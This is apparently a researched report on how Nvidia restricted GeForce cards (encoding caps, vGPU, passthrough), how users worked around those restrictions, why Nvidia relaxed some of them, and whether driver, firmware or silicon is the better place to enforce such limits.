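Ampere changed how a card is divided among virtual machines. A Turing or earlier card appears to the computer as one device, and Nvidia's host software creates the virtual devices and keeps the virtual machines' shares apart. A GeForce card supports this as well as a Tesla does, so giving it a false identity is enough to unlock virtual GPUs.

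Ampere and later professional cards use single-root input/output virtualization (SR-IOV), a hardware standard that lets one device appear to the computer as several. Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization* describes one physical function, which represents the whole card, and several virtual functions, which the hypervisor can assign to virtual machines. On Proxmox's RTX A5000, 24 virtual functions appeared beside the physical card after the administrator turned on SR-IOV. Nvidia's host software still creates the shares of the GPU, but on these cards it attaches each one to a virtual function.

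The card itself now has to provide virtual functions. If a GeForce card has none, changing its device ID on the host won't create them.

Nobody outside Nvidia seems to know exactly how the company disables SR-IOV. Shah thought it was "most likely disabled" in the firmware of unapproved cards. A participant in the Linux forum thread *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?* recalled that Nvidia had disabled it permanently with fuses on the chip, but gave no evidence. The questioner on Nvidia's forum asked whether the RTX 3090 lacked the hardware or had a lock in its firmware, and got no answer in the thread.

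The approved cards offer some indirect evidence that the limit is in firmware. An RTX A5000 ships with its monitor outputs on and vGPU unavailable. To use vGPU, the owner has to switch the card to a mode without displays, using an Nvidia tool that updates the card's firmware. The tool accepts only certain models. In *Does mobile version of A5000 support vGPU?*, the owner of a laptop with an A5000 reported that the tool would not change the mode. So on at least some Ampere cards, firmware affects whether vGPU can run, though Nvidia could be using fuses too. Either way, the obstacle is on the card and a patch to the host can't remove it, which matters for deciding where other checks should run.

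Nvidia cannot have introduced SR-IOV in response to vgpu_unlock, because the RTX 3090 went on sale in September 2020, four months before the first version of the project appeared. Shah attributes the change to performance. Blocking the patches may have been a side effect of a design Nvidia wanted for its data-centre customers.

### Unlocking in late 2026

The newest GeForce cards that people can unlock are still from the eight-year-old Turing generation. The Linux forum thread about the RTX 40 and RTX 50 series produced no working method for either. According to Cozystack, a cloud platform whose developers checked in April 2026, release 20 no longer uses the older kind of virtual device on Ada and Blackwell cards and relies on SR-IOV with Nvidia's own controls.

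Owners of Turing cards can still get patched drivers. PolloLoco's project added release 19.0 in September 2025. The 2026 Proxmox forum thread *older lts nvidia vgpu host drivers with newer kernel pve manager* describes branch 19 as the current long-term version. It is unclear whether a patch exists for release 20.

Release 20 may be harder to adapt for a different reason. Nvidia removed the Quadro RTX 6000 and RTX 8000 from its list for VMware, leaving the Tesla T4 as the only Turing card. If the Linux version made the same cut, an RTX 2080 Ti can no longer imitate the card it usually does. Volunteers could perhaps restore the old entries, as they did for Pascal. Owners of Pascal cards are worse off, because official support for branch 16, the last to include those cards, was due to end in July 2026. They can keep an old driver that receives no more security fixes, or combine a newer one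 with parts of the old release.

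## Checks of surroundings and the block on GeForce cards in virtual machines

Many home users run Linux and play games in a Windows virtual machine. They use passthrough, which is simpler than vGPU, to give the virtual machine its own graphics card. For almost seven years, Nvidia's Windows driver blocked GeForce cards in virtual machines. Most users got around the block by hiding the hypervisor from the driver, without modifying the driver itself. Nvidia removed the block in March 2021, and it is the only one of the three restrictions that the company has dropped completely.

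### What the user saw

At first, Windows started in the virtual machine, found the card and displayed a picture using its own basic driver. Once the user installed Nvidia's driver, the picture failed or Windows crashed, and Device Manager, the Windows list of hardware, showed "Code 43" beside the card. Windows shows this code when it has stopped a device because the driver reported a problem with it.

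According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*, the driver disabled GeForce cards in both Windows and Linux virtual machines, while professional cards did not have the problem. But Robert Dahlstrom, whose message Williamson (2018) quotes in *NVidia code 43 with Winddows 10 guest*, found that his GTX 1060 worked with Nvidia's own driver under Linux and gave Code 43 under Windows. He had installed the two systems on separate virtual disks of the same virtual machine. One card can't settle the matter, but his test suggests that the block was in the Windows driver.

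Users who saw Code 43 could not easily tell whether Nvidia had blocked their card or something else was wrong. Alex Williamson, a developer at the Linux company Red Hat who maintained much of the passthrough software, pointed out that an unplugged power cable could cause the same error (quoted in Marler, 2016, *Nvidia code 43 with Ubuntu 16.04 host*).

### How a driver can tell that it is in a virtual machine

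Any program can query the processor for its maker, model and features. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor can intercept this query and supply the answer, which by convention includes the hypervisor's own name. Linux's KVM returns a name based on its initials, and Microsoft's Hyper-V returns "Microsoft Hv".

Hypervisors announce themselves because the operating system can use the information. An operating system that knows it is running on KVM can use shortcuts that a physical computer does not offer, and can find out how much processor time the host has given to other work. But the announcement is voluntary, and a virtual machine whose hypervisor omits it looks like a physical computer in this respect, because a physical computer has no hypervisor to name.

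Nvidia's driver checked the card as well as its surroundings. Looking Glass' *NVIDIA Driver Error/Device Manager Error Code 43*, a page from a project that displays a virtual machine's screen on the host, describes a check for a virtual environment followed by a check of the card against a list of supported models. A GeForce card therefore failed only if the driver detected the virtual machine and found that the card was not on the list. A user could defeat the block by falsifying either result, but hiding the virtual machine was much easier than disguising the card.

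### The exchange over the hypervisor's name, 2014 to 2016

The block dates from spring 2014. On 1 June, in a proposal headed *kvm*, Williamson (2014) told the developers of QEMU that Nvidia's latest driver, 337.88, checked for KVM and gave Code 43 when it found it. QEMU simulates a virtual machine's hardware and usually works with KVM. Looking Glass gives the same driver version. *nVidia Code 43* (Jenkins, 2015) reports that one user later saw the error with an older driver, 337.50, but Code 43 has other causes, so this is weak evidence for an earlier date.

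Williamson had found that removing or changing KVM's name was enough to make the driver work. He proposed a QEMU option to hide KVM from the virtual machine, which would still be able to detect it by default.

The other developers liked the option but disagreed about the reasoning behind it. Michael Tokarev called it "a lost game" if Nvidia wanted to prevent passthrough, since the company would add cleverer checks in the next version. Williamson answered that Nvidia would then annoy more users and push them towards its competitor AMD. He also thought the option was useful whatever Nvidia did, because it would let developers test whether a fault came from KVM's special features and let cautious users give a virtual machine less to attack. Tokarev replied that he didn't oppose the option, only accepting an arms race. Another developer, Bandan Das, suggested leaving Nvidia out of the description,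 and Williamson asked whether that would help users.

Williamson's final version, dated 2 June, still named Nvidia in its first sentence. Two days later Bonzini (2014), who had said Nvidia's behaviour deserved bad press, submitted it to QEMU with a batch of other changes. The option appeared in QEMU 2.1. Williamson's *Add new 'kvm' domain feature and ability to hide KVM signature* then proposed adding the option to libvirt, software that many people use to configure their virtual machines.

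Users next ran into trouble with KVM's imitation of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. Windows contains shortcuts for running on Hyper-V, and KVM can imitate enough of it for Windows to use them, but Hyper-V's name is then also visible inside the virtual machine. In February 2015, after users reported a conflict with Nvidia's drivers, Derumier (2015), in *disable hyper-v enlightement for xvga pci passthrough*, had Proxmox turn these features off for passthrough. That September, Hendriansyah (2015), in *code 43*, advised a user to hide KVM and avoid every Hyper-V feature.

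The order of events suggests that Nvidia may have added this second check in response to QEMU's option. It is also possible that driver 337.88 already contained the check and that Williamson's test did not use the Hyper-V features. Nvidia never published the code.

Turning off the Hyper-V features got the card working but made Windows slower. On 2 October 2015, another proposal headed *kvm* (Williamson, 2015) offered a way to keep them on. Microsoft's documentation described the hypervisor's name as being only for reporting and diagnosis, so nothing in Windows should depend on it. QEMU could therefore let the user replace "Microsoft Hv" with any name of up to 12 characters. Windows would still use the features, and Nvidia's driver would not find the name it checked for.

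This worked. By April 2016, Godsey (2016) had explained in *Hyper-v enlightments on recent NVIDIA drivers?* that the driver detected Hyper-V only by its name, which users could change in QEMU 2.5 and later. In the same thread, Williamson (2016) noted that libvirt had added the setting less than three weeks earlier. Users of Unraid, an operating system for home servers, did not need to look for a setting. A poster in the Unraid forum thread *hyper v and nvidea gpus* reported that the test versions of release 6.2 solved the problem while keeping the Hyper-V features.

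The driver thus refused only the names on its list. Nvidia could have added more, but users could invent new ones faster. Requiring proof that the computer was physical would have been stricter, but ordinary computers can't provide such proof, and the hypervisor could fake any fact that the driver checked. A location check on an AI chip would face a similar difficulty if it relied on the computer around the chip, a problem covered in a later section.

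### Where hiding the name was not enough

Some users hid both names and still got Code 43. *GTX1060 Passthrough Error Code 43* (Coldbird, October 2016) describes a small program, run inside the virtual machine, which confirmed that neither name was visible. The card still failed. A third setting finally fixed the problem, which guides usually mentioned as an optional way to remove the card's audio device. Another participant had found that adding a simulated display to the virtual machine also easily produced the error.

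Cases like this led users to suspect further tricks, as the title of the thread with Dahlstrom's message shows. This was reasonable, but none of these reports shows that Nvidia added a third way to detect the hypervisor. Williamson had warned in *Cannot fix Error 43 for GTX 680 passed through to win 10* (2015), when he proposed the second option, that it would not fix every case of Code 43. QEMU itself could also cause the error. According to ArchWiki's *PCI passthrough via OVMF/Troubleshooting*, QEMU 4.0 changed how one type of virtual machine handles interrupts, the signals that hardware uses to get the processor's attention, which sometimes made Nvidia's driver fail.

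Tokarev's prediction came only partly true. The driver did react to a second name, perhaps because Nvidia added it, but the cleverer checks he expected do not appear in the later discussions. Programs can detect a virtual machine in other ways, such as timing certain operations or looking for simulated hardware, but Nvidia apparently did not use these methods, or did not use them well enough to stop most people.

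The block was more effective on other hypervisors. QEMU's options take effect when it runs with KVM but do nothing on Xen, another hypervisor. A user of Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system built on Xen, tried them and reported in *How to hide system info in HVM's to make nvidia driver work?* that a Windows 7 virtual machine still detected Xen and the driver still gave Code 43.

A business ran into the same obstacle on XCP-ng, another platform based on Xen. Its representative explained in *Hiding hypervisor from guest to prevent Nvidia Code 43* that the company wanted two cards in each of its servers, four in all. The professional Quadro P4000 worked but cost more than $1,000 a card, while a GeForce RTX 2070 was better value at nearly half the price. Hiding the hypervisor had worked perfectly when the company tested it on Proxmox, but the company liked XCP-ng and wanted to stay.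 Someone replied that a business could pay for the missing feature, since the software was open source.

Nvidia prices its professional cards for customers like this company. The driver check gave the company a reason to pay the higher price only because its hypervisor lacked an option that another free hypervisor had.

### What Nvidia said about the block

Nvidia seems to have said very little in public. The best-known description of its position is second-hand, from the thread *Code 43 "known bug" with Windows driver under KVM/Qemu* on Nvidia's developer forum. A user who ran design software in a virtual machine wrote there that the problem was "apparently" in the category "known bug, won't fix". The user had complained to Nvidia's support address and received a form reply pointing to the forum, where no answer from the company appeared. The user assumed that Nvidia left the problem alone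 to keep cheap cards out of data centres.

According to a participant in *Trying to get VFIO working on my laptop*, Nvidia supported passthrough only on separate Quadro cards from the K2000 upwards, which excluded GeForce cards and the graphics chips in some professional laptops. Williamson also described passthrough on GeForce cards as unsupported. When a user joked in October 2015 that Nvidia had broken the driver on purpose to sell Quadro cards, Williamson suspected "this is exactly why they disable it". He asked users not to report such problems to Nvidia support, because complaints might give the company more reason to act against passthrough.

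As with vGPU, lack of support does not explain the block, because Nvidia could have let the driver run without promising help. The claim of a bug is harder to dismiss. The driver already needed code for virtual machines because Nvidia supported professional cards in them, and a mistake in that code could have affected only GeForce cards.

However, a mistake of this kind should have depended on how the hypervisor behaved, and Williamson found that only its name mattered. The driver worked when KVM had a different name, and it worked with all the Hyper-V features on as long as the name was unfamiliar. Nvidia also left the supposed bug in place for almost seven years, and in 2021 presented its removal as a new feature, not a fix. StorageReview concluded that Nvidia had deliberately created the error to separate its consumer and business products. The evidence supports that conclusion, though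 Nvidia does not appear to have confirmed it.

### Changing what the driver was told

Users had to alter Nvidia's software to remove the encoding cap or unlock vGPU, but most people who passed a GeForce card to a virtual machine ran Nvidia's published driver unmodified. They instead changed what the hypervisor, which they controlled, reported to the driver.

Hiding the hypervisor with a setting saved users a great deal of work because, unlike the encoding patch, the setting stays in place when they update the driver. They did not have to wait for a volunteer to update a patch or interfere with the digital signature that Windows checks on drivers. The developers of QEMU, libvirt and Proxmox maintained the concealment, and they would have been maintaining their hypervisors anyway. Williamson also had other reasons for the option, so its place in QEMU did not depend on Nvidia's block.

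The method still worked only as long as Nvidia did not release a driver that checked for something else. The user on Nvidia's forum complained of having to use an older driver as well as change the virtual machine's settings. In *NVIDIA Adds Official Support for Virtualizing GeForce GPUs* (2021), Unraid's developers acknowledged their customers' worry that a future update would break passthrough.

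Users could also patch the Windows driver to skip the check, but they would then have to repeat the work for each release and get Windows to load an altered driver. Another option was to alter the card so that the driver identified it as a professional model. The driver would then accept the card even if it detected the virtual machine. A participant in *No more code error 43?*, a thread on the Qubes forum, pointed to a discussion elsewhere about turning GeForce cards into their professional counterparts, which had almost a thousand replies by spring 2021.

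Nobody seems to have counted how many people used each method. The advice on vfio-users, a mailing list for Linux passthrough users, was generally to hide the hypervisor. This is unsurprising, since changing a setting is easy to undo and altering a card may not be.

### The reversal of March 2021

On 30 March 2021 Nvidia released driver 465.89, which allowed GeForce passthrough to a virtual machine as a beta feature. The feature covered every GeForce and Titan card that the driver supported, meaning desktop cards from Kepler onwards and laptop chips from Maxwell onwards. It required a Linux host and a Windows 10 virtual machine.

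Casas's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards* reproduces the support article in which Nvidia set out the other terms. The feature supported one virtual machine and did not include SR-IOV, so anyone who wanted several virtual machines to share a card would still need a professional model. The computer also needed one GPU for the Linux host and another for the virtual machine. Techgage pointed out that the host could use the graphics built into an Intel processor, so not everyone had to buy a second card.

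The limit of one virtual machine changed little in practice, since passthrough never shares a card between machines. The article does not say whether someone with two GeForce cards could pass each to a different machine. Its explanation concerns several machines using "a single GPU", which suggests that the limit applied to each card.

Nvidia justified the change by saying that it would let Linux users play Windows-only games and let developers test Windows and Linux code on one computer. Both uses had existed in 2014, so they do not explain the timing of the change. Nvidia did not explain the earlier block in either document.

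Many users had been passing GeForce cards through to virtual machines for years, so one asked on vfio-users what was new about Nvidia's beta support. Kozicki (2021), in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, listed a commitment from Nvidia and said users no longer needed to hide the hypervisor. StorageReview thought "beta" was a generous description for a function that had long existed in the hardware, and compared the change to ticking a box.

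Users ran the first tests within a day. Kővágó (2021) installed the new driver in a virtual machine with a GTX 980, shut it down, and removed both settings that had hidden the hypervisor. The card started without Code 43. The virtual machine ran Windows 8.1, which was not on Nvidia's list, so the driver evidently did not enforce the restriction to Windows 10. Another user reported, in a thread that NyHoK (2021) started on Unraid's forum, that passthrough now worked without editing the configuration.

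Yen (2021) had less luck with the driver two weeks later, using a GTX 1050 Ti and a Windows 10 virtual machine, a combination that Nvidia's terms covered. The virtual machine froze during installation, and after a forced restart it crashed each time it started. The driver that Windows downloaded automatically worked normally. Because the installation froze rather than producing the Code 43 error, a fault in the new driver or in Yen's setup seems a likelier cause than a remaining block on virtual machines.

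The tester in the Qubes thread did get Code 43 with driver 465.89, using a Kepler-generation Quadro card on Xen. Nvidia's announcement covered only GeForce and Titan cards, and another participant noted that Nvidia didn't support passthrough on its cheapest professional cards. The tester's card may have been one of those, or the error may have had one of its many other causes.

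## Whether the patches made Nvidia give ground

Nvidia raised the encoding cap four times and dropped the passthrough block, each time after users had found ways around the restriction. Many users concluded that their workarounds had forced the changes. In a forum thread that arche (2024) started about the rise to eight sessions, one poster guessed that Nvidia had seen everyone patching their cards and "decided to do it for them". Another thought the company had realized it could not beat patches when a limit exists only in software, but added that without a cap it could not sell its Quadro cards.

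### Four meanings of "defeated"

People who say that users defeated a restriction may mean any of four things:

- *Removal*: someone gets a card to do what the restriction blocked.
- *Wide removal*: most people who want the function on a cheap card have it.
- *Loss of income*: the restriction no longer persuades buyers to choose the more expensive card.
- *Withdrawal*: the maker drops the restriction.

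Users can remove a restriction without making it unprofitable or causing its maker to withdraw it. A hobbyist who patches a GeForce card has still paid for it, so Nvidia loses money only if they would otherwise have bought a professional card. A restriction that thousands of hobbyists have removed can therefore still earn money from a few hundred companies. A maker can also withdraw a restriction that hardly anyone has removed, simply to please customers.

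| | Encoding cap | vGPU for approved cards only | Passthrough block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Yes | Only up to the Turing generation | Yes on KVM, harder on Xen |
| Time until the workaround | Probably one to three years, perhaps more | More than four years | Weeks |
| Upkeep | A new patch for each driver version | A new patch for each driver version | A setting that survives driver updates |
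| Wide removal | Probably, among people who run many streams | No, mostly owners of home servers | Probably, among Linux users with passthrough |
| Loss of income | Partial at most | No sign of it | Likely by 2021 |
| Withdrawal | No, but Nvidia raised the cap from 2 to 12 | No | Yes, in March 2021 |

The rows on wide removal and income are estimates, because nobody has counted the users and Nvidia does not publish how much it earns from a restriction. One catalogue entry for *nvidia-patch* shows about 4,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 278 copies. That is a lot for a tool with a narrow purpose, but small compared with the millions of GeForce cards Nvidia sells.

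The encoding patch could have led Nvidia to raise the cap only if the patch came first. FFmpeg users were already recommending it in July 2018, and it may go back to 2016. Sims's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams* wrongly dates it to 2021, which would put it after the first rise in the cap. The timing is clearer for vGPU. Nvidia's *GRID Licensing* (2016), a guide to an earlier version of the software, shows that the company was selling vGPU on three Tesla cards by November 2016, more than four years before the first text of *vgpu_unlock*, which dates from 28 January 2021.

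Nvidia withdrew the restriction that users removed fastest and with the least upkeep, and it has kept the one that took them longest, vGPU. This suggests that patches influenced Nvidia, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of patching from the effect of how much each restriction was worth to the company. vGPU was probably the most valuable of the three, which would also explain why Nvidia protected it best and gave up nothing on it.

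### Whether the limits had become pointless

Nvidia has given no reason for any of the changes. It raised the cap by editing a table on its website. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Enables GPU Passthrough for Virtual Machines on Consumer-Grade GeForce GPUs* (2021) prints Nvidia's notice on passthrough in full, and GamingOnLinux (2021) quotes the driver announcement, but neither text explains the change. The causes therefore have to be inferred from the timing and from the limits Nvidia kept.

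The argument that the patches made Nvidia give ground is that once the people who care most about a function can get it anyway, a restriction mainly affects those who have not heard of the workaround. They complain, and some of them buy from a competitor, while the restriction brings in little revenue, so Nvidia loses almost nothing by dropping it.

This fits the passthrough block best. By 2021, hypervisor developers had been maintaining the workaround for years, and Unraid was already telling its customers that GeForce passthrough worked, without Nvidia's support. But the block had been nearly as easy to avoid since 2014, more than six years before Nvidia dropped it, so something else must explain the timing.

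The explanation is weaker for the encoding limit, because Nvidia kept the cap. If Nvidia had thought the limit was useless, it would have had no reason to set it at 3, then 5, 8 and 12, or to leave the GTX 1630 at 3. Sims also reports that in 2023 Nvidia did not raise the limit on the professional cards that had a cap of three. Users were patching drivers for professional cards too. In 2018, for example, Dennis Mungai recommended the patch on FFmpeg's mailing list to the owner of a Quadro P4000, which he believed Nvidia had capped at two sessions. If patching had driven the decision, Nvidia would have had much the same reason to raise the cap on professional cards as on consumer ones.

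vGPU also counts against the idea that a working patch is enough. Users have been able to unlock Turing cards since early 2021, and Nvidia has never offered vGPU on any GeForce card.

### Competitors and ordinary customers

A commenter at Tom's Hardware credited Intel for the rise to five sessions. The commenter wrote that Intel's graphics cards were cheaper, encoded at nearly the same quality and had no artificial limits, and that people were building video-streaming servers with them. Someone setting up a home media server could therefore avoid both the cap and the patch by choosing Intel. Competition from Intel would also explain why Nvidia raised the cap on cards up to eight years old, since people using old GeForce cards in media servers might otherwise have replaced them with cheap Intel ones.

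The timing supports competition from Intel as an explanation for some of the rises. Intel's Arc cards came out in 2022, and Nvidia raised the cap from three to five the following March. The Arc cards cannot explain the rise from two to three in June 2020. Many Intel processors already included a video encoder, which one of the Emby posters had always used instead of a graphics card. But those processors had included encoders for years before 2020, so they do not explain the date either.

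Another reader of the same article had a simpler explanation. Windows has a game-recording feature that often occupies one session, so someone who streamed and recorded at the same time had already reached the old cap of three. Nvidia would have wanted to fix this even without the patches or Intel's graphics cards.

Nvidia may base its encoding cap on how many streams a household needs. In 2023 the owner of an RTX 3060 complained that the card could convert ten 4K films at once for smaller screens, so a cap of five halved its usefulness. By late 2024, with the cap at eight, a GTX 1080 Ti owner on the Emby forum expected to run out of televisions or network bandwidth before reaching it. A cap of eight no longer bothers a household, but it still restricts a company that wants to encode dozens of streams on cheap cards. If the point of the cap is to separate those two groups, Nvidia has to raise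 it as household use grows, and can do so without losing much income.

Competition may also have influenced the passthrough decision. Alex Williamson had predicted in 2014 that the block would push users towards AMD, and a GamingOnLinux reader later wondered whether Nvidia had realized that AMD's hardware was competitive again. But Nvidia would have felt little pressure from AMD to let several virtual machines share one card. A TechPowerUp commenter complained that AMD had decided not to enable SR-IOV, the hardware feature for sharing, on its consumer Vega cards. In its 2021 notice, Nvidia directed customers who wanted sharing to its professional cards.

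### Keeping business customers by contract

Relaxing a technical limit would cost Nvidia less if it had another way to stop companies from buying GeForce cards in bulk. Its driver licence has given it one since late 2017.

Under Nvidia's older GeForce licence, the company sells the card but only licenses the driver. Nvidia has little say over where a buyer puts the card, but it can set conditions on the driver, without which the card is of little use. The older licence already barred customers from using the driver to provide "commercial hosting services". Nvidia then added that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, which at the time mostly meant mining cryptocurrency.

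Sources disagree slightly about when Nvidia added the clause. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) found a copy of the licence in Google's cache, dated 31 December 2017, that did not contain it. The cached copy must have been out of date, because TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) had quoted the clause five days earlier. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the computer maker Lambda's forum, and the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet both date the change to 30 November 2017.

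Sakura rented out servers containing four of Nvidia's Titan X cards. According to its statement of 21 December 2017, which TechPowerUp reproduces in machine translation, Nvidia wrote that downloading the GeForce driver onto these servers infringed its copyright, and asked Sakura to stop offering them. Installing a program means copying it, and a copy that the licence does not permit can infringe copyright. Sakura stopped taking new orders for the Titan servers while it consulted experts, but kept renting out servers with Tesla cards. All this happened within three weeks of the licence change.

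An Nvidia spokesperson told The Register that the company had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for the heat and constant use of a data centre, and that the clause would discourage "misuse". The exception for blockchain processing makes this hard to accept as the whole reason, because mining also runs cards around the clock in crowded racks. Protecting sales of the more expensive Tesla cards is a more convincing motive. The Tesla V100 cost over $9,000 and the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti $699. The V100 was about 20 times as fast at the high-precision arithmetic that some scientific programs need, but an employee supporting a medical research institute told The Register that much of its data did not need that precision. Customers like this one had the most to gain from GeForce cards. Miners did not need a Tesla, so banning them from using GeForce cards would have lost Nvidia sales.

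The licence did not define a data centre. The spokesperson described data centres as larger deployments, often across several racks of servers, that give many users constant access to GPUs, and said Nvidia did not intend to stop researchers who worked on a smaller scale. Nvidia told users whose plans might break the terms to contact its sales department, which suggests it saw breaches partly as sales opportunities.

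Nvidia had removed the blockchain exception by the November 2023 version, and a copy dated February 2025 has the same terms. Both versions let people install GeForce drivers only on cards they own.

The order of events is consistent with Nvidia being able to relax the technical limits because the contract still bound its larger customers. The data-centre clause came two and a half years before the first rise in the cap and more than three years before the end of the passthrough block, but no document links the clause to either change. The clause also does not cover a small business that keeps a server in its own office, such as the company that wanted GeForce cards for its XCP-ng machines. The driver check had been the only obstacle for customers like that.

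Nvidia probably gave ground for a combination of these reasons. The licence reduced what it stood to lose by making concessions, while competition and the needs of streamers gave it a reason to make them. The patches probably mattered too, mainly because they further reduced what Nvidia could lose, and they mattered more for passthrough than for encoding.

### What the law allows Nvidia to do

The driver licence also covers the patches. The older version bans modifying the software, reverse engineering it (working out how a program works from its compiled form) and trying to obtain its source code. The 2023 version adds that users may not bypass "any technical limitation" in the software. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically and must destroy their copies of the driver.

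These terms apply differently to the three workarounds. The encoding patch changes a compiled file, which both versions of the licence forbid. vgpu_unlock changes a part of the kernel module that Nvidia supplies as source code. The 2023 licence lets users modify source code but prohibits getting past a check, which is the purpose of vgpu_unlock's change. The vGPU software may also have its own terms. Users who hid their hypervisor from the driver did not modify Nvidia's software. The ban on bypassing technical limitations might have applied to them, but Nvidia had already dropped the block by 2023.

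A licence binds only the people who accept it, and Nvidia would have to pursue them individually. Anti-circumvention law applies both to users and to people who distribute tools. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) bans breaking a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose.

Nvidia would have trouble applying this to the encoding cap. The cap controls how many streams a circuit will process, but the copyrighted work is the library, which anyone can read on the owner's disk. In a similar case, the printer maker Lexmark sued a firm whose chips got past a software check that rejected other companies' toner cartridges. In 2004 a US appeals court thought Lexmark was unlikely to win on this point, partly because anyone who bought the printer could read its program directly from memory. Nvidia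 might have a better argument about vGPU, where the check uses encryption to decide whether Nvidia's own licensed software will run. No court seems to have considered either question.

Similarly, the EU's 2009 directive on computer programs requires member states to act against people who distribute tools whose sole intended purpose is to remove a program's technical protection without permission. The directive also lets a lawful user decompile a program when that is essential to make another program work with it, and it voids contract terms that forbid this. Nvidia's blanket ban on reverse engineering is therefore partly unenforceable in the EU, although someone who decompiles a driver just to remove a cap could not easily claim this exception.

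The QEMU option that hides KVM would be particularly hard to challenge under either law, because it has other uses, such as helping developers find faults. It would be difficult to show that defeating Nvidia's check was its main purpose, let alone its only one.

### Why the projects stayed online

Nvidia does not appear to have sued anyone behind these projects or had their work taken down. GitHub hosts the encoding patch and vgpu_unlock and publishes the takedown notices it acts on, so a successful notice would probably be public, though a private warning might not be. The Sakura letter is the only known case in which Nvidia enforced these terms, and it concerned a commercial hosting company that had not patched anything.

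Other companies have acted very differently. According to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Hits Circumvention Tool Linkers With DMCA Trafficking Violations*, Nintendo had around 30 GitHub projects shut down over tools for getting past its protections. One of its notices argued that merely linking to a site with such tools broke the law. Shortly before the shutdowns, the company behind Yuzu, a program that runs Nintendo Switch games on other machines, had agreed within a week of being sued to pay $2.4 million.

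Nintendo's protections guard games that people could otherwise copy without paying, which is the situation Congress had in mind when it passed the DMCA. Someone who patches an Nvidia driver has already paid for the card and gets more use out of it. A lawsuit would have risked an unfavourable ruling and bad publicity among Nvidia's customers, to stop people who were mostly not going to buy a professional card. Nvidia has never said why it did not sue, so this explanation is also an inference.

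Using the patches could still be risky for a company, even though Nvidia has not acted. A business that sells video conversion on patched cards has an address, accounts and an auditor, and Sakura's case shows how quickly a letter can work. The XCP-ng customer who wanted cheap cards might well have accepted that risk, but a large hosting company would have more to lose.

### vGPU and workstation sales in the meantime

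While Nvidia made concessions to consumers, it became stricter with paying vGPU customers. In 2016, according to GRID Licensing, a virtual GPU without a licence ran "at full capability", and Windows users only saw a warning each time the licence request failed. The older GRID K1 and K2 cards needed no licence. In current releases, a virtual machine without a licence gets only restricted use of its share of the GPU. The vGPU restriction is the only one of this kind that Nvidia checks through a licence system, and its customers are mostly companies with contracts and software budgets.

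After vgpu_unlock appeared, Nvidia extended vGPU to its A40 and A100 80GB data-centre cards, and by 2026 the software had reached release 20.1. Under Nvidia's enterprise software licence, the right to use a program depends on an order form and payment of the fees.

Nvidia does not report vGPU revenue separately, so nobody outside the company can measure what the unlocking cost it. Its annual reports do show revenue for professional visualization, the segment that includes workstation cards. That revenue was about $1.05 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2021, just as vgpu_unlock came out. It doubled to about $2.1 billion the next year, when GeForce owners gained both unofficial vGPU and official passthrough, and then fell to about $1.5 billion in each of the following two years. The shortage of graphics cards and the move to working from home probably had far more to do with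 these swings than any patch.

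## Driver, signed firmware or silicon as the place of enforcement

When a GeForce owner tries to exceed the limit on simultaneous video encodes, a library on the host computer blocks the extra encode, although the card's encoding circuit could handle it. The library is the place of enforcement, where a check determines whether a function may run, and this can be separate from the hardware that performs the function. Users removed the encoding cap, the vGPU restriction on older cards and the passthrough block by changing software that ran on their own computers.

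A vendor can instead enforce a restriction in the card's signed firmware or silicon. The location alone does not show how well a restriction will hold. Nvidia has described one restriction as spread across the driver, firmware and chip, and has left others to the driver on cards that always run signed firmware.

### Four tests

The place of enforcement matters because it determines who can alter the check. The owner of a computer can replace the encoding library and, on Linux, rebuild the kernel module, but can't edit signed firmware. If the check is a circuit in the chip, nobody can edit it.

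A signature on the code or its data protects it only if users can't get the signing key. Nvidia's vGPU check failed because the key that verified the approved list could also sign new entries, and that key was on the customer's computer. Only Nvidia can sign the card's firmware, so the card rejects firmware from anyone else but still accepts any that Nvidia signs by mistake.

A check can also be defeated by giving it false information. Most people who got past the passthrough block did this through the hypervisor and left Nvidia's code unchanged. Moving the check into firmware would not have helped much, since the card also depends on the host for information about the rest of the computer.

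Nvidia's driver restrictions mostly block functions the card can already perform, so those functions work once the check is removed. A check is harder to remove if the function depends on the code that contains it.

The firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which took over management tasks from the driver, illustrates the difference. According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, cards from Turing onwards use this firmware by default, but the owner can tell the driver to disable it. If Nvidia put a check there, the owner of a Turing card could avoid it by moving those tasks back to the host. The owner of a Blackwell card could not, at least with Nvidia's own driver, because Blackwell works only with the published kernel modules, which Nvidia says depend on the GSP.

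### How a card checks its firmware

The owner's computer stores the firmware files and sends them to the card, so the card has to do the checking. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes the process on Ampere, the generation of the RTX 30 series:

1. A processor on the card runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. This code verifies the signature on a small loading program.
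3. The loading program verifies the GSP's main firmware and starts it.

The host can ask the card to start, but each program runs only after something already trusted has checked it. The documentation page *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* says that firmware stored on the card has already checked and started some of the other processors before the host's driver loads.

Nvidia simplified the process in Hopper, the generation of the H100, and kept the new design for Blackwell. According to the documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor starts as soon as the card has power and checks itself before the driver is running. The driver then sends it a single message with the location of the next piece of firmware, its signature and a public key to verify the signature. The card presumably compares this key with something stored in the chip, since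 the check would be worthless if the card accepted any key.

Host software can still change some settings without replacing the firmware. The same security processor gives access to settings that turn on vGPU, memory error correction and confidential computing. These settings are stored on the card, but whether the owner can switch one on depends on which requests the firmware accepts.

### The mining limiter on the RTX 3060

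In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Miners earn coins by having their cards guess solutions to a mathematical puzzle, and a card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would slow down when it detected Ethereum mining. According to DV Hardware, the limiter would cut the hash rate roughly in half.

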